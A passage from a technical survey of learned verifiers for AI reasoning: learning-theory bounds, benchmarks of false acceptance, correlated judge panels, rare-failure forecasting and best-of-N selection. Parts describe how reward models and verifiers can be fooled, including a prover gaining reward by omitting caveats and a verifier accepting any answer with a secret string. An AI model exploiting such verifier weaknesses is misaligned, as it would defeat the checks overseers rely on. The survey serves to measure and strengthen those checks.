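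When the possible steps are few enough to enumerate, a user can also solve the problems with the checker. Suppose a problem has a single correct solution of 20 steps, with 1,000 options for each step. The user can try first steps until the checker accepts one, then do the same for each later step, and reach the solution after at most 20,000 calls. So learning such a checker is not much easier than learning to solve the problems. This no longer holds if the checker may wait until the end of a trace to reject it. Balcan and colleagues give the example of logical formulas satisfied by exactly one assignment of true and false to their variables. Checking a complete assignment is easy, but under a standard assumption no efficient algorithm can find the satisfying assignment for every such formula.

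### Problems with many correct solutions

Most mathematical problems have too many correct solutions to list. In the third setting, the learner receives one randomly chosen correct trace for each training problem and no faulty traces. For all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems, its checker must reject every faulty trace and accept at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the correct ones, weighted by how often the trusted source produces them.

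The learner keeps every candidate that accepts all the training traces. It accepts a new trace only if every remaining candidate does. When $H$ has a structure described below, this method is the closure algorithm, which learning theorists had already studied for problems where one kind of error is unacceptable.

The resulting checker never accepts a faulty trace, even on problems that don't come from $D$. The target accepts all correct traces, so it always remains among the candidates, and the checker accepts only traces that the target accepts. This would be true even with no training data, when the checker would accept only traces that every member of $H$ accepts. Soundness comes entirely from the assumption that the target is in $H$. The data only make the checker accept more correct traces.

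That can take an enormous amount of data. The final checker depends on which set of candidates remains, and there are $2^{|H|}$ possible sets. For any set whose members would together reject more than a share $\eta\varepsilon$ of correct traces, the chance that all of its members survive the training data is at most $(1-\eta\varepsilon)^m$. Adding up over all the sets, as in the earlier proof, gives a sufficient sample size of

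$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\eta\varepsilon}\Big(|H|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

This is linear in $|H|$ where the earlier bounds were logarithmic. For a general class with $2^{1000}$ members, it exceeds $10^{300}$.

For some classes, a cleverer algorithm would not help. Balcan and colleagues show this by taking a single problem and dividing all possible traces into $|H|$ groups of roughly equal size. Candidate $i$ rejects the traces in group $i$ and accepts all others. One randomly chosen group is faulty, and the learner sees only correct traces, each of which shows that its group is not the faulty one. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and the learner has seen 250 traces. At least 750 groups could still be faulty, all with equal probability. To accept half of the correct traces, the checker must accept traces from about 250 of these groups, so it accepts a faulty trace with probability of about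 1/3. In general, $|H|/4$ examples are not enough for soundness with even 50% completeness. With $2^{1000}$ candidates of this kind, that means even $2^{998}$ examples would be too few.

The class of 1,000 rules has just as many members but is much easier. If two checkers each allow a set of rules, the checker that allows only the rules common to both sets is also in $H$. Learning theorists call such a class intersection-closed. The closure algorithm's output is then always a member of $H$, so the proof has to consider only $|H|$ possible outputs instead of $2^{|H|}$, and the logarithm returns:

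$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\eta\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

With $\eta=\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, about 7 million correct traces are enough. The learned checker allows only the rules it has seen in correct traces. It rejects rule 817, which caused the problem in simple verification, because no correct trace contains it. It also rejects valid rules that do not appear in the training data.

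The difference comes from how much a learner can infer from one example. A correct trace that uses 20 rules shows that all 20 are valid wherever they occur. In the class built for the lower bound, a correct trace establishes validity only within its own group.

### Learning online with a soundness budget

In *Verify to Amplify*, four of the same researchers and Kiriaki Fragkia drop the assumption that examples come from a fixed distribution. The learner faces an arbitrary sequence of problems and traces, and a prover may have written each trace in response to earlier verdicts. In each round, the learner predicts where the first faulty step is, or that there is none, and an expert then reveals the answer. A prediction that is too late or misses the fault altogether is a soundness mistake, while one that is too early is a completeness mistake.

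A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most about $\log_2|H|$ mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. In the worst case, which comes from a class with little structure, a perfectly sound learner makes $|H|-1$ mistakes. For the 1,000 rules, it makes at most 1,000, because each mistake reveals another valid rule.

Balcan and colleagues study the cases between these extremes by allowing the learner at most $k$ soundness mistakes and asking how few mistakes it can make in total. They describe the problem as a game against an adversary who presents a step, waits for the learner's answer, and then declares the opposite answer correct. The adversary's plan is a binary tree in which each node holds a partial solution whose last step the learner must judge, with one branch for the true answer "yes" and one for "no". For each path, some candidate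 in $H$ must agree with all the answers along it, because otherwise the adversary would contradict the assumption that the target is in $H$. If the learner accepts a step, the adversary follows the "no" branch and causes a soundness mistake. If the learner rejects it, the adversary follows the "yes" branch and causes a completeness mistake.

The **soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension** of $H$ at budget $k$ is the largest $m$ for which the adversary has a tree where every path with at most $k$ "no" branches has length at least $m$. It extends the ordinary Littlestone dimension, which counts soundness and completeness mistakes equally. Balcan and colleagues prove that it equals the fewest total mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee within the budget. One algorithm makes at most $k$ soundness mistakes and at most $m$ mistakes overall, and an adversary can force $m$ mistakes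 on any deterministic algorithm that respects the budget. The optimal algorithm chooses whichever answer would leave the easier problem if wrong.

For a class of a million candidates, their general upper bound falls from 999,999 mistakes at $k=0$ to 1,413 at $k=1$ and 181 at $k=2$. The exact trade-off depends on the class, and they compute it for several. One class has two groups of steps. Suppose the first has 100 common steps, exactly 30 of them wrong, and the second has 10,000 rare steps, exactly one of them wrong. $H$ contains a checker for every possible choice of wrong steps.

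| Soundness mistakes allowed | Fewest total mistakes the learner can guarantee | How to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,069 | Reject every step not yet known to be correct |
| 1 to 30 | 71 | Reject unknown common steps, accept unknown rare ones |
| 31 or more | 31 | Accept every step not yet known to be wrong |

Allowing one false acceptance prevents 9,998 mistakes, but allowing another 29 prevents no further mistakes. A developer who allowed none out of caution would get a verifier that is nearly useless on rare steps for a long time.

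The researchers also solve the problem for a learner with a fixed penalty for each kind of mistake. In this example, the learner should reject unknown rare steps only if the penalty for a false acceptance is at least 9,999 times the penalty for a false rejection. For common steps, the threshold is only 70/30, or about 2.3. Not every class allows such a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. In one infinite class based on $d$-dimensional geometry, a learner allowed fewer than $d-1$ soundness mistakes cannot succeed with any finite number of completeness mistakes.

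### Improving a weak prover

A learned verifier can make an unreliable prover (a "weak generator" in the paper) much more reliable. Suppose the prover's next step is correct with probability at least $\alpha$ after any correct beginning. Without the verifier, its chance of completing an $L$-step solution may be as low as $\alpha^L$, which is about one in a million for $\alpha=0.5$ and $L=20$.

With a verifier, the prover can propose candidates for each step until the verifier accepts one, before moving on to the next step. If the verifier rejects about $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{L}{\delta}$ proposals in a row, the system gives up and answers "I don't know". In the example with $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 16 proposals per step. With a perfect verifier, the chance of giving up on a solvable problem would be less than 1%.

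To train the verifier, Balcan and colleagues run this same procedure on problems drawn from $D$ while an expert labels the steps. The online learner updates the verifier when it makes a mistake, which produces a sequence of candidate verifiers. The developer then tests them on new problems and keeps one with low error rates. Let $M_s$ and $M_c$ be the most soundness and completeness mistakes that the online learner can make, let $\gamma$ be the share of problems on which the prover reaches the success rate $\alpha$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a target error rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training,

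$$\Pr[\text{wrong solution}]\;\le\;\varepsilon_s=\varepsilon\,\frac{M_s}{M_s+M_c},$$

$$\Pr[\text{“I don't know”}]\;\le\;(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s+\delta,\qquad \varepsilon_c=\varepsilon\,\frac{M_c}{M_s+M_c}.$$

The two groups of steps with a budget of one have $M_s=1$ and $M_c=70$. If the developer sets $\varepsilon=0.071$, the system gives a wrong solution on at most 0.1% of problems. If $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$ as well, it abstains on at most about 13%. A perfectly sound learner has $M_s=0$, so its system never gives a wrong solution, but it needs far more training problems to abstain as rarely. The result also covers a group of provers if at least one is good enough at each step, so provers with different strengths can together solve problems that none could solve alone.

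### Learning only from an expert's transcripts

Behaviour cloning trains a model on transcripts of a perfect verifier, such as a careful human expert, working with the prover. This is simpler than training on the learner's own interactions, but Balcan and colleagues prove that it can give a much higher soundness error. A perfect verifier never makes the mistakes that lead to the most dangerous situations, so the transcripts don't include those situations.

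The proof uses $n$ common steps and a much larger number of rare ones. Exactly one of the rare steps is wrong. The prover usually proposes rare steps and occasionally common ones, but if the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the prover starts proposing the wrong rare step half the time. The expert never rejects a correct step, so this change never occurs in the $m$ transcripts. The transcripts probably do not contain the wrong rare step either, and they leave most of the common steps unlabelled.

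If a verifier trained on these transcripts rejects rare steps it has not seen, it rejects a large share of correct proposals. If it accepts them, it probably accepts the wrong one too, and its soundness error is then at least of order $n/m$ whether it accepts or rejects unseen common steps. Accepting them leads directly to false acceptances. Rejecting them sometimes means rejecting a correct step, after which the prover proposes the wrong rare step and the verifier accepts it. A learner that trains on its own interactions triggers this change in the prover's behaviour during training and learns from the expert which rare step is wrong. Its soundness error is of order $1/m$, up to logarithmic factors, while its completeness error is of order $n/m$.

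The gap therefore grows in proportion to $n$, but the proven constants are small. With $n=100$, 30% of the common steps wrong and $m=10{,}000$ transcripts, the lower bound on the soundness error is only about one in 100,000. The prover is also an artificial worst case. Still, the result identifies a real weakness in expert transcripts, because a seemingly harmless false rejection can push the prover into situations the transcripts don't cover.

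Training does not always require an expert to be present. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has all of them, a program can label any step by checking whether it continues one of them. The learner still trains on its own interactions, with these solutions in place of the expert.

### Certifying a model from an untrusted party

Related work studies how a client can check a model that someone else has trained. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, in which an untrusted prover offers a classifier and claims that its error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in some class. The client can estimate the classifier's own error from a few labelled samples. It is harder to establish that nothing else in the class does much better. For some classes,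 the prover can point to regions of the data that no single member of the class can classify all correctly, and the client can use samples to check that these regions are as common as claimed. For one class of VC dimension $d$, this takes roughly $\sqrt d$ samples, compared with roughly $d$ for learning from scratch. For another, verification needs about as many samples as learning. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves a general lower bound that also grows as $\sqrt d$. In refereed learning, the client has two competing provers, at least one of them honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows that the client can then use a single query to the ground truth to choose between two models and get one whose error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model. When the provers disagree about a total over all inputs,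 the client makes them narrow the dispute to half of the inputs, then a quarter, and so on until it can check a single input itself. In general, the honest prover may need exponential time.

Both kinds of protocol are sound against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power, but they certify a model's average error over a distribution of inputs. If that model is itself a verifier, the client learns only that it is sound on average.

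### How realistic the assumptions are

**The target is in $H$.** This is the most important assumption because the closure algorithm's soundness depends entirely on it. Balcan and colleagues discuss a class of $K$ language models used as verifiers. The assumption then means that one of the $K$ models never makes a mistake, which is not true of any existing set of language-model judges. They also prove results without the assumption, but these guarantee only that the learned checker does almost as well as the best candidate in $H$. For simple verification, its error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best candidate's, and the required sample grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. For $2^{1000}$ candidates, their proof gives about 14 million traces instead of 70,000. For trustable verification with few solutions, the share of problems on which the learned checker fails is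 at most $\varepsilon$ above the best candidate's share. This guarantee is of little use if a determined prover can fool every candidate on almost every problem.

Neural networks also make $H$ very large. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ settings, and the bound for simple verification then gives a sample size of about a trillion labelled traces. In practice, networks often generalise from much less data than such counts suggest, but this is evidence about average error on familiar inputs. The closure algorithm is also impractical for such a class, because no one could find every network that fits the data and check that they all agree. According to the 2026 paper, its online algorithms may also be computationally inefficient.

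The framework assumes that a checker can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. This suits algebra and formal rules fairly well, but travel plans less well. If the last booking puts a plan over budget, that booking is the first step to break a constraint, but the real mistake may have been an expensive hotel chosen much earlier. A valid step can also lead to a dead end. The result on weak provers rules this out by requiring that the prover can always continue a correct beginning, so the expert must in effect judge whether each step makes progress as well as whether it is valid. Many recent process reward models instead estimate the probability that a partial solution will end in success, and Balcan and colleagues leave analyzing such scores to future work.

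**An expert labels the first error correctly.** In the example with 20 steps and 16 proposals for each, the expert may have to label up to 320 steps per problem. The first stage of training uses about 8,000 problems at the error rates given above, so the total could reach 2.6 million labels. If the expert marks even one faulty trace as correct, the closure algorithm discards every candidate that rejects it, including the target, so the learned checker is certain to accept that trace. In the example with 1,000 rules, the checker also accepts the invalid rule everywhere else, so a prover that discovers the rule can use it on any problem. Balcan and colleagues list noisy expert feedback as an open question.

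**The distribution of problems must stay the same.** Trustable verification holds however the prover writes its traces, but only while the distribution of problems is unchanged. If users move on to harder problems, the share on which the verifier is unsound may rise above $\varepsilon$. The closure algorithm is an exception as long as the target is in $H$, since unfamiliar problems can then cause only false rejections. The online mistake bounds also hold for any sequence of problems, but they require an expert to keep correcting the verifier. They limit how many mistakes occur but not when, so a verifier that has been right for a year may still make its one permitted soundness mistake on an important problem.

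## Estimating how often a learned verifier accepts wrong answers

The sample bounds of learning theory are too large to be useful for big neural networks, so developers measure a verifier's error rate directly. They collect outputs from some prover, label them right or wrong, run the verifier on the wrong ones and count the acceptances. For a deterministic verifier $V$, the result is an estimate of

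$$\alpha(P,D)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[V(x,P(x))=1\;\big|\;c(x,P(x))=0\big],$$

where $P$ is the prover and $D$ the distribution of problems. A different prover makes different mistakes, so $\alpha$ can change even if nobody touches the verifier. The measurement is evidence of soundness on average for the prover that wrote the test outputs. It is useful to someone who will run the verifier on that prover's work, on similar problems, and much less useful to anyone else.

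### How many wrong outputs a test needs

Suppose the verifier accepts none of $n$ independently drawn wrong outputs. If its true false acceptance rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

To certify a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 wrong outputs, none of which the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts one, the tester needs about 47,000 for the same bound, and if it accepts two, about 63,000.

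Wrong outputs become scarce as provers improve. A prover that is right 60% of the time produces 30,000 wrong outputs in 75,000 attempts, but one that is right 99% of the time needs three million attempts to produce as many. The tester also needs labels with an error rate below the false acceptance rate they hope to certify. If one in 1,000 of the outputs labelled wrong is in fact right, the 30,000 will include about 30 right answers. A good verifier will accept most of these, and the tester must re-examine each one to tell it from a real false acceptance. Labelling error rates can be much higher in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a case in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, because the reference answers were incomplete or the program that compared answers had failed.

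The bound also assumes independent draws. A tester who takes $m$ outputs per problem will often get the same mistake several times. If the verifier's errors on the same problem have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ outputs are equivalent to roughly $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts for one answer checker, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. With $m=8$ and $\rho=0.53$, 30,000 outputs are equivalent to about 6,400 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,100.

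### What the benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks contain far fewer than 30,000 wrong outputs. They are useful for ranking verifiers, but even a perfect score would not be enough evidence that a verifier's error rate is very low.

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems, in which human annotators marked the errors. The usual score is F1, which here means the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. F1 doesn't show which kind of solution a verifier gets wrong more often. A verifier with 95% accuracy on correct solutions and 70% on faulty ones gets 0.81, and so does a verifier with the two figures swapped, although the first fails on six times as many faulty solutions. Rejecting a faulty solution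 but picking the wrong step also counts as a failure, so the failure rate on faulty solutions is an upper limit on the false acceptance rate.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports initial results in which process reward models generally did poorly on problems harder than those in standard datasets, and often did worse than general-purpose models prompted to criticise each step. Good step labels still matter a great deal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a training method that beats an ordinary supervised process reward model by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, scored best overall in its comparison. A model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low.

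*Hard2Verify* (2025) applies the same kind of test to stronger provers. It uses proofs written by frontier models, with naturally occurring mistakes, and counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. It has only 200 proofs, so even if a verifier accepted no faulty ones, the upper bound on its false acceptance rate would be at least 1.5%.

Other benchmarks test the narrower skill of deciding whether an output agrees with a reference answer that the verifier can see. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 questions with one right and one wrong output each, and at least two people checked every label. It also includes a hard set of 1,000 outputs, 709 of them wrong, on which five strong models had split three to two. The paper reports accuracy, which combines false acceptances and false rejections, but the counts of right and wrong outputs limit what the false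 acceptance rate can be. On the first set, for example, gpt-oss-120b made 83 errors, so it wrongly accepted between 0% and 8.3% of the 1,000 wrong outputs.

| Verifier | Accuracy, main set | Possible false acceptance rate | Accuracy, hard set | Possible false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 0–8.3% | 87.9% | 0–17.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 0–14.9% | 87.9% | 0–17.1% |
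| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 0–13.7% | 72.6% | 0–38.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 0–12.4% | 70.6% | 0.4–41.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 0–33.5% | 54.7% | 22.8–63.9% |

A verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9% on the hard set, slightly more than Qwen3-235B-A22B. Llama-3.3-70B made 453 errors on this set, which has only 291 correct outputs, so it must have accepted at least 162 wrong ones. Yan and colleagues kept only outputs on which the five models disagreed. This makes the set easier by excluding wrong outputs that all five accepted.

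When the verifier could not see the reference answer, accuracy on the main set fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 94.0% to 75.8% for Qwen3-8B. The lower figures are more relevant when nobody knows the answer in advance.

CompassVerifier-32B, in the table, is a model trained specifically for this matching task. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces both the model and a benchmark called VerifierBench. Liu, Liu and colleagues started with 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models, discarded those on which simple verifiers agreed, and had people label many of the disputed ones. CompassVerifier-32B reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1, but its accuracy was 95.1% on knowledge questions and only 84.1% on mathematics. About 7% of the responses are invalid, such as those that stop partway or repeat themselves endlessly. General-purpose models were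 noticeably worse at recognising these than at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a prover could easily produce them in bulk.

The wrong outputs in these benchmarks are mostly ordinary mistakes. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which instead tests reward models on flawed answers designed to look good. Lawyers wrote or revised questions and sound answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one defect, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the pairs of sound and flawed answers. The test set has 967 pairs, including some from an existing general-purpose benchmark.

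Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely with the type of defect. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the sound answer higher in every pair of one kind with broken reasoning, but in only 21.4% of pairs where the defect was a removed caveat. A prover that learned to leave out caveats would usually gain reward from that model. Larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model was right in 79.9% of pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter one in 82.8%.

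These figures are not false acceptance rates, because the reward models only ranked two answers and nobody set a threshold for acceptance. They also do not measure the worst case, because GPT-5-mini wrote the defective answers without optimising them against any of the eight models. A prover that optimised its answers against them might fool them more often.

### Stronger provers make errors that are harder to catch

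*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the rate of accepting wrong answers depends on the prover. It tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, with each model judging the outputs of all 15. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on general knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning, all with known answers that the verifiers could not see. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

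Strong provers fail mainly on hard problems, while weak ones fail on problems of all difficulties, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only problems that every prover had answered incorrectly at least once in its sampled attempts. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer per prover, and they averaged the results over eight repetitions of the draw.

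On the same mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. False acceptance rose with the prover's strength in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers. This trend persisted when Zhou and colleagues changed the verification prompt, used a much larger verifier with 235 billion parameters, or used models that reason at length before answering. The acceptance rate for right answers was already high for most provers and rose only slightly with the prover's strength.

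The likely reason is that weak provers make obvious mistakes. They contradict themselves, get simple arithmetic wrong or never state an answer. A strong prover is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution reads well. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for obvious mistakes in 98,782 wrong answers, and it found fewer as the provers got stronger. That model may miss subtle contradictions in fluent text, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

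Two other factors could contribute to the size of the drop. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may make some of the same errors, although that cannot explain the same trend in verifiers from other developers. Some reference answers may also be wrong. In those cases, a strong prover will often give the correct answer and the verifier will be right to accept it, but the answer will be counted as a mistake. For this to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes would have to be correct answers.

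How much a stronger verifier helps depends on the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the prover. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that solved the problems better also judged solutions better. On hard mathematics problems, the average of their acceptance rate for right answers and their rejection rate for wrong ones levelled off at about 0.65. GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the provers got stronger, because both verifiers missed more errors.

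Part of the difficulty is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so the wrong answers they accept are the mistakes they share with the prover. A verifier that always gets a three-option multiple-choice question wrong will reject every right answer. It will also accept about half of the wrong answers if the prover picks between the two wrong options at random. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why some verifiers did worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning problems.

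More data from the original prover would not have revealed the problem. If a developer had tested Qwen2.5-72B on 30,000 independent wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 0.32 plus or minus 0.005. The rate for answers by Qwen3-32B differs from 0.32 by about 100 times that margin. A developer has to measure the rate again whenever the prover changes, and it changes continually when it is trained against the verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

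Testing a verifier on several provers is more informative than testing it on one, but it cannot establish soundness against a limited class of provers. The error rate for the class is the highest rate of any prover in it, which may be higher than the rate for any prover tested. Bounding the error rates for several provers at once also takes more samples. To have 95% confidence in ten bounds at once, a tester can require 99.5% confidence in each. If the verifier accepts no wrong outputs in the test, a bound of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 53,000 wrong outputs per prover, or 530,000 in total.

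### Panels of judges

A developer could try to reduce the rate by using several judges and accepting an output only if all or most of them agree. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, a judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators was the ground truth.

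Kohli recorded whether each judge was wrong on each item and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. If $k$ votes have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average pairwise correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their mean is $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)/k$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes, gives the effective number of votes:

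$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $k=9$ judges and a measured average correlation of $\bar\phi=0.391$, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%, while in a simulation with independent errors it was right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent.

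Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. Pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Having the judges reason before answering lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful labels, since annotators disagree about many of the items and the nine judges may reasonably side with a large minority. But the effective number was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate set of paired answers with fixed labels. Kohli did not test mathematical proofs or long answers.

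The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, but doesn't determine how often all the judges accept the same wrong output. Suppose each judge accepts 10% of wrong outputs. On 39% of wrong outputs, all the judges give the same verdict, and on the rest they decide independently, so the correlation between any two judges is 0.39. Two judges then both accept a wrong output 4.5% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. Nine judges all accept it 3.9% of the time, compared with one in a billion if they were independent. Going from two judges to nine lowers the rate by only 0.6 percentage points, because the remaining 3.9% comes from shared verdicts, which adding judges doesn't change.

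Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar limit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. Averaging 16 evaluations raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. If 15 votes were independent and each 74.7% accurate, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Most of the judge's errors evidently came from the model and the task, so more samples did not remove them.

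### Extrapolating to failures nobody has observed

Testing directly for very low failure rates takes many samples, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for harmful responses by language models. A query that has never produced a harmful response may still have, say, a 0.1% chance of producing one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and study how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

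Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Under an assumption from extreme value theory about the shape of the tail, for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta},$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $\beta$. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and then extrapolate.

A tester could try the same method on a verifier that samples its verdicts, replacing queries with wrong outputs and the elicitation probability with the probability of acceptance. Suppose that the top one in 100 wrong outputs has a 0.1% chance of acceptance, and the top one in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The tester may not have seen any acceptances yet. Between these two points, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and the formula predicts that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The predicted acceptance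 probability is therefore 4.6% for the top one in 10,000, 13% for the top one in 100,000 and 26% for the top one in a million.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming failure, but not to certify an upper bound on the highest probability.

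The method assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that whoever writes them does not adapt to the model. For a verifier, this means that the same prover produces the later answers and gets no feedback from the verifier. The formula must also stay accurate in the tail far beyond the ten points used to fit it, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about 100,000 queries. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts any answer followed by one secret string, nothing in the sample would indicate that the string exists, so the method would miss the flaw and someone would have to search for it.

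### What to report

A test result should include enough detail for a reader to judge whether it applies to their own prover. A good report might read as follows (the numbers are made up):

Model A produced 12,000 wrong solutions, each to a different problem, and the verifier accepted 2 of them at a threshold of 0.9, so the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate is 1 in 1,900. On the same set of problems, it accepted 31 of 4,000 wrong solutions by the stronger model B, for an upper bound of 1 in 100. It rejected 8% of A's correct solutions and 5% of B's. Two mathematicians checked every accepted solution and a random sample of 500 rejected ones. Neither model had access to the verifier or its verdicts.

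The report should also identify the versions of all the models, the verifier's prompt, the source of the problems and how the provers sampled their solutions. It should say whether the verifier sees a reference answer, since the same model may do far worse without one. For a panel of judges, the developer should directly measure and report how often the whole panel accepts wrong outputs, because this rate can't be calculated from the judges' individual rates alone.

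The report should also break down false acceptances by type. An overall rate of 1% is more worrying if every mistake involves a missing caveat than if the mistakes have nothing in common, because a prover can learn to leave out the caveat every time. If anyone has attacked the verifier, the report should describe the methods, the number of attempts and the access the attackers had, and list their successes separately from the ordinary error rate. Even the 1.0% bound may not hold for a prover that is stronger than model B or receives the verifier's feedback, so readers with such a prover should run a new test.

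## Choosing among many candidates with an imperfect verifier

Ordinary tests measure a verifier's errors on unselected outputs. In use, developers often draw many candidates and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N), or keep drawing until one passes (rejection sampling). Both methods favor candidates with high scores, including wrong ones that the verifier has scored too highly. The prover need not be adversarial or have access to the verifier for this to happen.

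Choosing among a prover's candidates is the mildest adversary a verifier can face, since it can only return outputs the prover would have produced anyway. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the prover produces that exploit by accident and on how many candidates are drawn.

### The accuracy of accepted answers

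Suppose a share $p$ of a prover's candidates for some problem are right. The verifier accepts right candidates at rate $T$ and wrong ones at rate $F$. Then a share $pT$ of all candidates are right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)F$ are wrong and accepted, so the accuracy of accepted answers is

$$A=\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right candidates ($T=0.9$) and 5% of wrong ones ($F=0.05$). If half of the candidates are right, about 95% of the accepted ones are right. This falls to 67% if one candidate in ten is right, and to 15% if one in a hundred is. The verifier's error rates are the same in all three cases, but in the last case 99 of every 100 candidates are wrong, so it accepts on average about 5 wrong candidates and 0.9 right ones per hundred.

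Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by $T/F$, which is 18 here. For 95% of accepted candidates to be right when only one candidate in a hundred is, acceptance would have to multiply the odds by about 1,900. With $T$ still at 0.9, that requires a false acceptance rate of about one in 2,100. People usually sample heavily when a problem is hard for the prover, which is also when an accepted answer is least reliable.

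### The ceiling on resampling

In rejection sampling, each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so the first accepted candidate is right with probability $A$ however long the search took. More draws make it more likely that some candidate passes, but they don't make the passing candidate more likely to be right. If the user stops after $N$ draws, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

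$$S_N=A\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big),\qquad s=pT+(1-p)F.$$

When one candidate in a hundred is correct, the example verifier accepts something after 17 draws on average. Within 100 draws, the user gets a correct answer 15% of the time, a wrong one 84% of the time, and no answer 0.2% of the time. False rejections do much less damage than false acceptances, because the user can draw again.

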